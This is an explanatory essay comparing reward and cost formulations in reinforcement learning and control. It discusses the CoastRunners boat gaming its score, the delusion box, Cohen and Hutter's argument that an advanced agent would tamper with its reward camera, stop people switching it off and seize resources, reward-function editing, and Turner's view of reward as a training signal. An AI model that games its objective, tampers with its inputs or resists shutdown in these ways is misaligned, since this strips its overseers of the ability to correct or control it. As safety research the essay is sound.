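OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand that the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course.

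The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal racing benchmark. The program instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

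Clark and Amodei blamed a "misspecified reward function" and wrote that such a function encourages an agent to "subvert its environment" by putting reward signals ahead of other measures of success. This suggests a choice between two aims, but the program had no other measure of success to neglect, because only the researchers knew that the boat was supposed to finish. Clark and Amodei also hoped to specify goals that agents could not misinterpret, although here people had misjudged the score. The boat earned its points under the ordinary rules of the game, unlike an agent that interferes with the reward signal itself.

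"Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild" proposed learning from human demonstrations, asking people to evaluate the program's runs, or training on many similar games to infer a "common sense" reward. It warned that the last method could also fail, because a program trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant in a setting where it was much more dangerous.

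DeepMind (2020) later described the same run in less psychological language, keeping the word "reward" but not suggesting that the agent was subverting anything. In that account, a shaping reward for hitting green blocks changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles. This description makes the points sound like hints that a designer had added, when they were the game's own score.

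### The same run described with costs

Suppose a normal race lasts two minutes and passes 30 targets, while one circle in the lagoon takes ten seconds and hits three. (These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the 20% difference.) If each target has a cost of −1, the total cost is −30 for finishing and −36 for circling, so a controller that minimizes cost will circle. If the race allows four minutes, circling reaches −72, and even a large bonus for finishing might not be enough to make the controller finish.

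This description avoids suggesting that the boat misbehaved. It also prompts an engineer to look for a term that depends on the boat's position along the course, and the objective has no such term. An engineer who started from cost might have chosen the time taken to finish, as in the minimum-time problems that interested Bellman. Circling in the lagoon would then only have added to the cost, although, as with the bicycle, a beginner would seldom have reached the finish by accident.

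The language of control could also have misled someone here. The boat steered well enough to hit the targets just as they reappeared, and better steering would have raised its score. But engineers usually regard persistent circling as a fault in the feedback, like the swinging of the pole under a controller that always pushed with full force, so they might have tried to adjust the steering.

The word "reward" may have made this failure easier to foresee, even though it made the result sound more deliberate. Someone who imagines a player interested only in points might well predict that the player would seek a place where targets reappear quickly. A list of costs contains the same information but does not prompt anyone to imagine the player.

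The boat differs from Doyle's controller mainly in how visible the failure is to the designer. Doyle's controller fails by the designer's own standard, but the boat did better than people on the measure the researchers had chosen, so they had to watch it to discover the problem.

### Wiener's warning about purpose

Norbert Wiener, a founder of control theory whose wartime filter minimized the mean-square error, had already described a similar failure in learning machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He wrote that if the rules for winning a war game differ from what a country actually wants, the machine may achieve "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cares about. He compared this with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps carrying water until he nearly drowns. Wiener argued that people who cannot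 intervene in time need to be sure that the purpose they have put into the machine is the one they really want.

Wiener evidently saw the danger even though he worked with errors and costs. But he explained it with the word "purpose", which ordinarily describes a mind. He had defended this use 17 years earlier in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Its goals were to classify behavior by studying only an object's inputs, its outputs and how the two are related, and to stress the importance of purpose.

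The essay grew out of wartime work on a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering says in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior in terms of negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between the current state and some other state. A thermostat that heats a room until it reaches 20 degrees has a purpose in this sense, while a heater on a timer does not. The definition requires no feelings, so it resembles Skinner's treatment of reinforcement more than everyday talk about intentions. It is also close to minimizing a cost.

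Wiener was not entirely comfortable with the word "purpose". In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he called it, along with words such as "soul", "grossly inadequate to precise scientific thinking". *The Things We Do* points out that the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics* lists purpose only in connection with "purpose tremor", a medical condition. But the mentalistic word made his warning easy to state, because a person and a machine can fail to share a purpose, while a mean-square error has no obvious counterpart in what a country wants.

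In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-authored the theorem on potential-based bonuses, extends the warning to several fields. He observes that control theory minimizes costs, statistics minimizes losses, economics maximizes utility and reinforcement learning maximizes rewards. In his view, all of them are flawed because a person specifies a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it as though it were complete and correct. He proposes that machines remain uncertain about what people want and learn more from how people behave.

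If Russell is right, changing from reward to cost cannot remove the flaw. Control engineers might reply that their objectives were hardly fixed, since they kept changing Q and R until they liked the result. That defense depends on having time to test a design and someone competent to judge it. It is weaker in the case that worried Wiener, where a machine acts too fast for people to correct it. Doyle showed that relying on a single value for the motor's strength was dangerous when the real value could differ slightly. Engineers can leave a margin for such errors in the model, and Russell similarly asks designers to allow for errors in the objective.

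### Treating means as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example in which a small error in the objective leads to the worst possible behavior. An agent moves between three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the next is a means to an end and has a reward of −1, and the last is the end itself and has a large reward, say 100.

Suppose each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time, so leaving takes 100 steps on average. From the middle state, the agent can stay or move on to the last state. After one step in the last state, it returns to the common state. If the agent moves on from the middle state immediately, a full trip takes 102 steps on average.

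Now suppose the designer gives the middle state a reward of 5 instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress.

| Policy | Average reward per step, true objective | Average reward per step, faulty objective |
|---|---|---|
| Keep making the full trip | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Reach the middle state and stay there | −1 | 5 |

The agent does best under the faulty objective by staying in the middle state forever, which is the worst policy under the true one. Any reward above 0.99 for the middle state would have the same effect, even though 0.99 is less than 1% of the reward for the last state.

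Marklund and colleagues describe this error as mixing reward with value. The middle state has a high value because it leads to the large reward, but its own reward is low. In this example, an objective made of 97% reward and 3% value is enough to keep the agent in the middle. They also prove that for any fixed degree of mixing, however small, the agent will stay there if the final reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. The theorem covers only this three-state system, but they expect similar failures wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in.

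Such an objective can also be learned instead of written by hand. To learn a reward function, people are often shown pairs of short clips and asked which they prefer. The usual method assumes that they compare only the rewards within each clip, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may dislike the taste of vegetables and simply want to be healthy, but an assistant that concludes she enjoys them will cook more. If the clips show single moves and people judge them by their later consequences, the method learns value instead of reward, even with unlimited data.

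Something similar apparently happened in a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high while the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an automated therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It learns that getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute is good, and keeps repeating this exercise because a cured patient would stop coming.

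The kind of bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell recommend would avoid this problem. It rewards the agent for changes in value, so an agent that stays on the ladder gets no further bonus if there is no discounting.

In control terms, the designer has used the cost-to-go as the cost of a single step. For a regulator, this mistake is fairly harmless. In the one-dimensional example where a deviation x doubles at every step, the cost of a step was x² + u² and the cost-to-go was 4.24x². Using 4.24x² as the cost of each step would give the law u = −2x, which removes the whole deviation in one step. The force would be somewhat greater than intended, but the system would still reach the target, because both functions are smallest there and the controller can keep the system there indefinitely. The agent with three states, by contrast, can remain in the middle state forever but cannot remain in its best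 state for more than one step. The mistake is therefore less harmful for a regulator because of its task, whether the designer writes a cost or a reward.

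## Two planning agents, one maximizing reward and one minimizing cost

The racing boat pursued a score that was a poor measure of racing. Several researchers have argued that a capable enough agent could go wrong even if its designers chose exactly the right measure, because the agent could take control of the equipment that reports it. Their arguments concern agents that plan, meaning that they predict the results of possible actions and choose the actions with the best predicted total. (Policies trained to act without planning raise separate questions.)

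These researchers write about reward. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has proposed a planning agent that minimizes a cost. The company he founded to build such systems expects them to be controllable and safe. The two designs are described in different terms and come with different predictions, so comparing them is a good test of whether the terms explain the difference in predictions.

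### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what a perfect planner would do if it could alter its own inputs. They based their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows how a planner that makes no mistakes would pursue a given objective.

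At each step, the agent receives an observation that includes a reward between 0 and 1. The observation first passes through a "delusion box". Every action has two parts: an ordinary action in the world and a program for the box. The box applies this program to the observations that pass through it. At the start, the box leaves them unchanged.

An agent that maximizes reward will program the box to output a reward of 1 at every step, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would always pay the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

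P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If the agent ordinarily expects a reward of 0.6, the threshold is 71%.

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others that receive no reward. One has a goal defined by what it observes. If the goal is to see a tidy room, the agent benefits from having the box show it one whenever that takes fewer steps than tidying. Another tries to predict its observations correctly, so it programs the box to make them predictable. The last tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. It avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has written itself.

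Three of the four agents therefore use the box, and two of those three have no reward to maximize. The success of all three depends on their inputs alone. Having something to minimize does not keep an agent from using the box either. Ring and Orseau describe the knowledge-seeking agent as minimizing a probability, but the prediction-seeking agent, which uses the box all the time, could equally be described as minimizing errors.

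To state the result in terms of cost, let the observation include a cost c = 1 − r. The agent now programs the box to output 0. If the ordinary cost averages c̄, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + c̄), which is again 71% when c̄ = 0.4.

In the second half of the paper, the world can also overwrite the agent's code. Once an agent has fixed its reward at 1, it has little left to protect except the program that keeps the reward there. Ring and Orseau examine a simplified case in which the only other possible program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box's output to zero. If the reward-maximizing agent knows its environment, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as informal arguments rather than proofs. According to the reference article *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on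 the risks of AI, had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward.

### A number on a display

Ring and Orseau gave their agent a device for altering its inputs. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would work out on its own how to alter its inputs with ordinary objects.

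Cohen and Hutter explain their central example in an article for The Decoder. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect this reward.

After a while, its records might look like the first three rows of this table:

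| Step | Box displays | Camera sees | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 4, with a paper marked "1" in front of the camera | 0.54 | 1 | 1 |

Under Cohen's *distal* model, reward equals the number on the box, and under the *proximal* model, it equals the number the camera sees. Both hypotheses fit the first three rows perfectly. A million more rows of this kind would leave the odds between them unchanged, because evidence shifts the odds only when it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. These rows also can't distinguish either model from the hypothesis that reward comes from the world being good, since the display has always matched the state of the world.

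The paper in step 4 lets the agent tell the two models apart. The reward depends on the camera, so the agent discards the distal model and tries to maximize what the camera sees. Leaving the paper in place would work for a time, but people would notice and switch the agent off. Over a long period, the agent's best plan is to prevent anyone from interfering and use as much energy as possible to protect the camera from people, asteroids and cosmic rays. Cohen and Hutter conclude that this would leave no energy for humans to live on.

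In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen goes through six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not begin by considering the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
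4. Experiments to tell them apart are cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it enough power to secure its reward.
6. An advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

A calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions combine. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and ordinarily earns 0.6 per step by improving the world. It gives the proximal model a probability of 1%, and to run an experiment it must forgo one step's reward. If the proximal model is right, the agent could then earn 1 instead of 0.6 in each of the other 999 steps, ignoring any reward it would lose by defending the camera. The expected gain from the experiment is therefore 0.01 × 0.4 × 999, or about 4, which is more than the 0.6 forgone. With only five steps left, the expected gain would be 0.016, and the agent would not experiment. It would not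 experiment with 1,000 steps left either if it thought the distal model was a billion times more likely than the proximal one.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Cohen himself described agents that violate some of these assumptions. He expects a chess program to violate the third. For a program that knows only the board, "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler theory than one that includes Earth and a computer whose record of the game somebody could alter. An agent that plans only an hour ahead would violate the fourth, because experiments would use up too much of the time it plans for. Designers could violate the fifth by sealing the agent in a room with the person who gives it rewards and having it plan only for the period before the door opens. Cohen also designed a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome among its plausible models. It violates the second assumption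 and avoids doing anything very new.

One of the interviewers suggested that designers could teach the agent the difference by holding up the paper themselves a few times during training. Cohen replied that they would need some way to tell the agent that those rewards did not count, such as pressing a button. The proximal model would then need only a small amendment, that reward equals what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. The amendment makes the model more complicated, and Cohen thought it worth investigating whether designers could make it so complicated that the agent would never consider it.

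Another interviewer objected that altering one cell in the computer's memory would be easier than taking over the world. Cohen agreed that the agent might alter the cell, but said it would still have to stop people from switching it off afterwards. This answer depends heavily on the last two assumptions. The first four are enough to give the agent an incentive to tamper, but whether it would do so depends on what it can get away with. Cohen thinks that an agent too weak to overpower people would avoid doing anything that looked bad, since it would lose all its later reward if it were switched off.

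### The same display with costs

Suppose the box instead displays how bad the world is, from 0 for perfect to 1 for as bad as possible, and the agent minimizes the total of the numbers it receives. The distal model now attributes the cost to the display, and the proximal model attributes it to the camera. Both still fit the same records, and a paper marked "0" distinguishes them. In the calculation above, the ordinary cost is 0.4 per step, and success would reduce it to zero for 999 steps, so the experiment is again worth about 4. The last two assumptions are about power and competition and don't involve the signal. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the word "reward" at any step.

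It does depend on a constant, as with the robot that could leave through a door or drive off a ledge. In the table below, the agent has 100 steps left. It can secure the camera and receive the best possible number at every step, or let people switch it off, after which it receives nothing.

| Signal | Total if it secures the camera | Total if people switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) | 100 | 0 |
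| Cost from 0 (worst) to −1 (best) | −100 | 0 |
| Cost from 1 (worst) to 0 (best) | 0 | 0 |

With the costs in the last row, the agent has no reason to resist being switched off, and it would prefer being switched off to any plan that risked a positive cost. The control engineer's habit of assigning zero to the ideal state could therefore affect whether an agent resists. A reward that runs from −1 to 0 would have the same effect. This is not a reliable safeguard, because an agent that incurs a cost at every step may try to get itself switched off when people need it to work. If the designer also assigns a cost to the steps after the agent is switched off, the agent will again have a reason to resist.

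### LeCun's cost module

LeCun (2022) described his design in the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. A *world model* predicts the next state from a given state and action. A cost module assigns a number to each state, and an *actor* searches for the actions with the lowest total cost.

Slides from a talk by LeCun (2022) show how the search works. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module assigns a cost to each. The actor then changes the sequence to reduce the total cost. LeCun suggests several methods for this, including dynamic programming. The actor then carries out the first action or the first few. Control engineers call this kind of search, with repeated replanning, model-predictive control. The agent can also train a separate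 policy to imitate the results, so that it doesn't have to plan every familiar action.

The cost module has two parts. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the *intrinsic cost* as a fixed function of the state that measures immediate harm, such as damage to the agent or the violation of a constraint the designers wrote in. The *trainable critic* learns to predict future intrinsic costs, so it estimates the cost-to-go, much like the critic in the 1983 pole balancer.

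Suppose a delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step that a parcel remains undelivered and 5 for each step that its battery is below 20%. It plans three steps ahead and uses the critic to estimate the cost after that.

| Plan | Cost of the next three steps | Critic's estimate of later costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel, then recharge | 3 | 10, for two steps to the charger on a low battery | 13 |
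| Recharge, then deliver the parcel | 3 | 3, for three steps to the customer | 6 |

The robot recharges first. A person watching might say it was hungry, which fits LeCun's own description. He says the intrinsic cost measures the agent's "discomfort". He compares a high cost to pain and a low or negative cost to pleasure, and gives hunger as another example. Excessive force on a robot's body would correspond to pain, and a low battery to hunger. He also lists possible social drives, including one that makes praise from humans "rewarding".

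Steven Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, quotes LeCun taking the comparison further. LeCun suggests that pain and pleasure in animals may come from brain structures that resemble the intrinsic cost, while fear and elation may come from structures that anticipate outcomes, as the critic does. He concludes that such agents "will inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". His account of a machine that minimizes a cost is about as mentalistic as any account of reward, and Skinner and even Thorndike were more cautious in describing their animals.

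LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Neither learning nor outside intervention should be able to change it. If the agent could learn to assign no cost to running into people, it would soon stop planning to avoid them. The critic can keep learning because it only has to predict future intrinsic cost.

In lecture slides a year later, LeCun (2023) called the approach "objective-driven AI" and described these systems as able to learn, reason and plan. The cost module still computes "discomfort" in this version. After leaving Meta in late 2025, he founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) to build such systems. In June 2026 he said its world models would predict what happens next and choose the best actions on that basis, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026).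 The company's intended applications include industrial process control, a traditional subject of control engineering. Its statement of aims, quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, promises systems that are "controllable and safe".

LeCun was equally confident in October 2026, when Forlini (2026) interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* about recent incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue. According to *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026), he attributed the incidents to leaks in the agents' sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. This explains how the agents got out but not why they acted as they did. We also can't learn much about his own design from the incidents, because the agents involved were not built on it.

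### An observed signal and a known function

Cohen's agent receives its reward as a number from outside and has to work out what produces it, whereas LeCun's agent contains the function that computes its cost and can apply it to a future it has only predicted. If LeCun's agent considered holding a paper in front of a camera, its world model would predict a world that was the same except for the position of the paper. The intrinsic cost of that world would be just as high, so the agent would have no reason to do it.

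Daniel Dewey drew this distinction in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that a reinforcement learning agent has reward itself as its goal, whatever the designers meant the reward to stand for. He described an alternative agent that uses a utility function it already has to evaluate its whole predicted history, including its own actions. If nobody can write down the right function, the agent can consider several candidates and weight each by its probability. The designers then have to specify what counts as evidence for each candidate, and they need not count a number that the agent itself wrote on a piece of paper.

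A known function is not enough. The goal-seeking agent in the delusion box paper also had a fixed function, but it depended only on observations, so a picture of a tidy room scored as high as a real one.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates two ways of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, or it can leave the function unchanged and feed it false information. The program for the heated room can illustrate both with costs.

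Suppose this program can edit the file that contains its cost function. The room is at 18 degrees, and heating it to 20 costs a total of 6. Editing the file so that every temperature costs zero takes one step with the heater off, which costs 4. If the program calculates the cost of each future step using whatever function the file will contain at that time, editing costs 4 in total, which is less than heating, so it edits the file. If it uses its current function for every future step, editing leads to a cold room that costs 4 at every step, so it heats the room.

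Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call the better method *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for "reward function". It removes the agent's incentive to edit its reward function, but an agent that expects people to change the function later may try to stop them, because the changed agent would do worse by the present function. The paper also describes a variant in which the agent plans as though its present function will always apply, so it has no reason to change the function or to prevent a change.

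LeCun's rule that nobody may modify the intrinsic cost prevents tampering, but it also prevents people from correcting the cost. Control engineers would find this restriction awkward, because they expect to change Q and R repeatedly before they are satisfied with a regulator.

The program can also leave the file alone and hold a warm cup against the thermometer. This lowers its cost if the cost depends on the thermometer's reading, but not if it depends on the predicted temperature of the room. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* favors the second kind of objective as a natural way to avoid "wireheading", a term for this behavior that alludes to experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes. Such an objective needs an accurate model of the world, but Hibbard argues that an agent without one will have simpler problems, like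 a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Whether a fixed cost escapes Cohen's argument

Cohen's argument in its original form doesn't apply to LeCun's agent, because the agent doesn't have to guess what determines its cost. Finding that a camera can be fooled would not change its objective. But the cost may still depend on the instruments rather than on the world.

The delivery robot, for instance, is supposed to avoid a low battery, but it can measure the charge only through a gauge. In all its experience, the battery has been low exactly when the gauge has read low. A world model trained to predict sensor readings may represent the charge, the reading or a mixture of the two, and the designers have to connect the fixed cost module to one of these. If they connect it to the reading, the robot can keep the cost low by jamming the gauge. The designers therefore have to deal with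 Cohen's distinction between distal and proximal models when they connect the module.

The connection may also stop being correct, because the intrinsic cost is immutable while the world model continues to learn. A variable that once represented the battery's charge may come to represent something slightly different. The problem is harder for more abstract objectives. Byrnes argues that the design leaves a technical alignment problem unsolved, and a fixed module would certainly need a solution to that problem to recognize human welfare among learned variables.

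The critic can also lead the agent to tamper with the gauge. It learns from stored episodes of states and the intrinsic costs that followed them. If the gauge once jammed by accident and the cost then stayed at zero, the critic will learn that a jammed gauge predicts low costs. When the robot next considers a plan that ends with the gauge jammed, the critic's low cost estimate will favor that plan. To this extent, the agent's planning does depend on an observed signal.

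LeCun's social drives raise the same difficulty. An agent whose cost falls when it hears praise might try to deserve the praise, or it might find a way to hear it without deserving it. Cohen discusses a nearly identical case with Hear This Idea, in which a chatbot that aims to hear "perfect, that's great" could interfere with what its microphone picks up. He also argues that an agent that does many different tasks must learn what people want as it goes along, so it has to treat some observation as information about its goal. A fixed cost for low batteries doesn't specify which parcel a robot should deliver. The robot has a reason to fake the customer's words if the words themselves reduce its cost, but if it treats them as evidence of what the customer wants, as Dewey suggested, it can ignore words that it has faked.

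Known functions are not peculiar to cost. Cohen remarks that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, might be better described as optimal control than as reinforcement learning, because its designers gave it the rules of the game. It maximizes a reward for winning, but it can work out from the rules which positions are won. The two distinctions can therefore be combined in all four ways:

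| What the agent plans with | Worded as reward | Worded as cost |
|---|---|---|
| A number observed from outside | Cohen's agent secures the camera to keep the number high | The same agent secures the camera to keep the number low |
| A known function of predicted states | A chess program looks for moves that win | LeCun's robot recharges before its battery is low |

The expected behavior differs between the rows but not between the columns. But many people will have met only the top left and bottom right cells, which match the usual pictures of reward and cost in the two fields. They may therefore assume that a reward is an input the agent could capture and that a cost is a calculation with nothing to capture. These assumptions are wrong for designs in the other two cells.

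An agent in the bottom row can still be dangerous if its function is wrong, or even if its function is right. Cohen concedes that an agent that believes the distal model, and so tries to improve the world, might seek power to make sure everything goes well. LeCun's intrinsic cost includes damage to the agent, so a planner that predicts such damage has a reason to prevent it, whether or not it considers tampering with a sensor.

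## The dispute over whether the word reward misled researchers

A planning agent such as Cohen's maximizes reward by definition. Trial-and-error training makes a policy's rewarded actions more frequent, but the policy may or may not aim at reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that researchers had wrongly assumed that it does, and he put part of the blame on the word "reward". Turner, who had written a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, said he had made the same assumption.

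### Turner's claim about trained policies

Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as a system that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over the finished task when it can have only one. If the task is to eat a pizza, it would choose the reward signal over the pizza. It need not explicitly represent reward.

He claims that deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks, will not produce agents that mainly value their reward signal for its own sake. He also claims that reward does not express how good an outcome is. He says its role during training is to "chisel" cognition into the network.

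Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. At those moments, the robot's network is presumably processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the updates strengthen the computations that deal with them. The robot may later figure out that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button then, because past updates have strengthened its computations for dealing with trash. Pressing the button would only train the robot to press buttons, and a robot whose goal is to put trash away would avoid that.

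Turner complains that "reward" has "suggestive pleasurable connotations" in ordinary English and proposes "cognition-updater" instead. It sounds natural to say that a robot would seize a button to get more reward, but odd to say that it would do so to have its cognition updated.

Turner also answers two technical arguments for expecting agents that seek to maximize reward. The first is that some learning methods provably converge to the policy with the highest total reward. He replies that the proofs assume the agent tries everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects for agents that get high reward. He replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly pursue other things. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking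 reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects.

Turner made an exception for AIXI, the theoretical planner behind the delusion box, which explicitly maximizes reward. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of its environment. The note narrowed his claim, because the original text had suggested that the main lessons also applied to methods with a model.

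### One parameter and two actions

REINFORCE, a method of this kind, is simple enough to work through by hand. Ronald Williams, who had helped Sutton and Barto describe reinforcement learning to control engineers, published it in 1992. After the policy takes an action a and receives a reward r, the algorithm changes the policy's parameter θ:

change in θ = α × r × (derivative of log π(a) with respect to θ).

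Here π(a) is the probability the policy gave the action, and α is the step size. The derivative is positive if raising θ would make the action more likely and negative if it would make the action less likely.

Suppose there are only two actions, A and B, and the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, each action has a probability of 0.5, and the derivative is 0.5 if the policy took A and −0.5 if it took B. Let α be 0.1.

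A designer who wants the policy to choose A could give a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B. Then θ rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 when the policy samples A and stays the same when it samples B. The designer could instead assign B a cost of 1, which means r = −1, and A a cost of 0. Then θ rises by 0.1 × (−1) × (−0.5) = 0.05 when the policy samples B and stays the same when it samples A. The policy samples each action half the time, so the expected change in θ is 0.025 in both cases.

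| r for A | r for B | Change in θ after A | Change in θ after B | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.025 |

The expected change is α × π(A) × π(B) times the difference between the two values of r, which is 1 in every row. In the last row, both actions earn a positive reward, so sampling either one makes it more likely. The policy still drifts toward A because A's steps are larger.

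The schemes do differ in how evenly the policy learns. Once the probability of A has reached 0.9, a reward for A raises θ by 0.01 on nine steps out of ten, while a cost for B raises it by 0.09 on one step in ten. Both average 0.009 per step, but learning from the cost is less even. Programmers often reduce this unevenness by subtracting an estimate of the usual reward, which gives something like the third row. As with the pole balancer, renaming the reward as a cost with the opposite sign changes nothing on any step.

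In all these versions, r only multiplies a change to θ. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) describes reward as roughly a learning rate for each example, which is correct for this policy. The finished policy is the number θ. It doesn't store r, predict it or take it as an input, and it would go on choosing A if the designer deleted the reward function.

There is more room for doubt with a large network, even though the update works the same way. The update may strengthen whatever led the network to choose A, whether that was a calculation that A would get a high score or something like habit. Turner accepts this. In his pizza example, a person who eats while thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be becomes more likely to act for the sake of reward. The formula alone therefore isn't enough to tell what a trained network aims at, because that also depends on what the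 network was already computing when it earned its rewards and on what else it tried.

### A hundred dogs and no biscuits

Sam Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, restated part of Turner's argument after discovering that he himself had misunderstood how reinforcement learning works. He starts with an explanation he might have given his parents. In this explanation, a dog that likes biscuits gets one when it sits, so it learns to sit to get more, and a computer learns in the same way to get more reward.

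Ringer thinks this is wrong for ordinary reinforcement learning. The model acts, and the training program then scores the recorded actions and adjusts the model's parameters. If the model were conscious, it would wake up with no memories, act, fall unconscious and wake up again, slightly altered. He compares this to a trainer who asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the rest. The trainer eventually has a dog that sits on command, without ever rewarding a dog.

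Ringer describes a case in which thinking of reward as an incentive had confused him. Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. Ringer had supposed that the agent wanted the coin during training and then somehow came to want the right-hand side instead. But "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, so training could have produced either rule. Assigning a cost to every run that missed the coin would also have left the two rules tied. Ringer had lacked an account of how training works, and using the word "cost" would not have given him one.

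Ringer goes too far when he says that a learned goal will obviously not be "get more reward" because the model never sees the reward. People can't see genetic fitness either, but they can read about it and try to have as many descendants as possible. A model that knows how people train models could form an idea of its score. Programmers can also give a model its reward as an input.

Ringer ends by asking readers to restate arguments about AI without the word "reward" and notice whether they become less convincing. When he did this with the argument that models will deceive people to get reward, it became two arguments. The first is that people may mistakenly approve of bad behavior, and training will then make that behavior more common. The second is that training may produce a model that pursues some internal goal closely correlated with high scores, and deception may serve that goal. Ringer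 still considered deception quite possible, but he no longer thought it certain that a model would set out to game its training.

### Who had made the mistake

Several readers of Turner's essay agreed with much of it but doubted that many researchers needed it. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, had made a similar point in his introduction to AI safety. Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger said that the basic idea was already in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), where they and their co-writers warned that a trained network may pursue a different objective from the one used to train it. Another reader quoted Eric Drexler, who had written in 2019 that reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to agents that seek reward. All of these people had used the word "reward" without concluding that trained agents must want it.

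Turner answered that people kept making the mistake even when they could state the principle. He said a senior researcher had made it when asked what a particular training run would produce, and had then acknowledged it. Turner also cited *Reward is Enough*, a 2021 paper by DeepMind researchers, as evidence that specialists in reinforcement learning did not understand the point. Ngo objected that maximizing reward could drive intelligent behavior whether or not the trained policy aimed at reward. Turner conceded that he had misunderstood part of the paper.

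Ngo proposed distinguishing what the learning algorithm optimizes from what the resulting policy optimizes. A biologist can say that evolution optimizes genetic fitness while recognizing that people don't pursue it. Similarly, a textbook can say that reinforcement learning maximizes reward without claiming that the trained policy wants reward.

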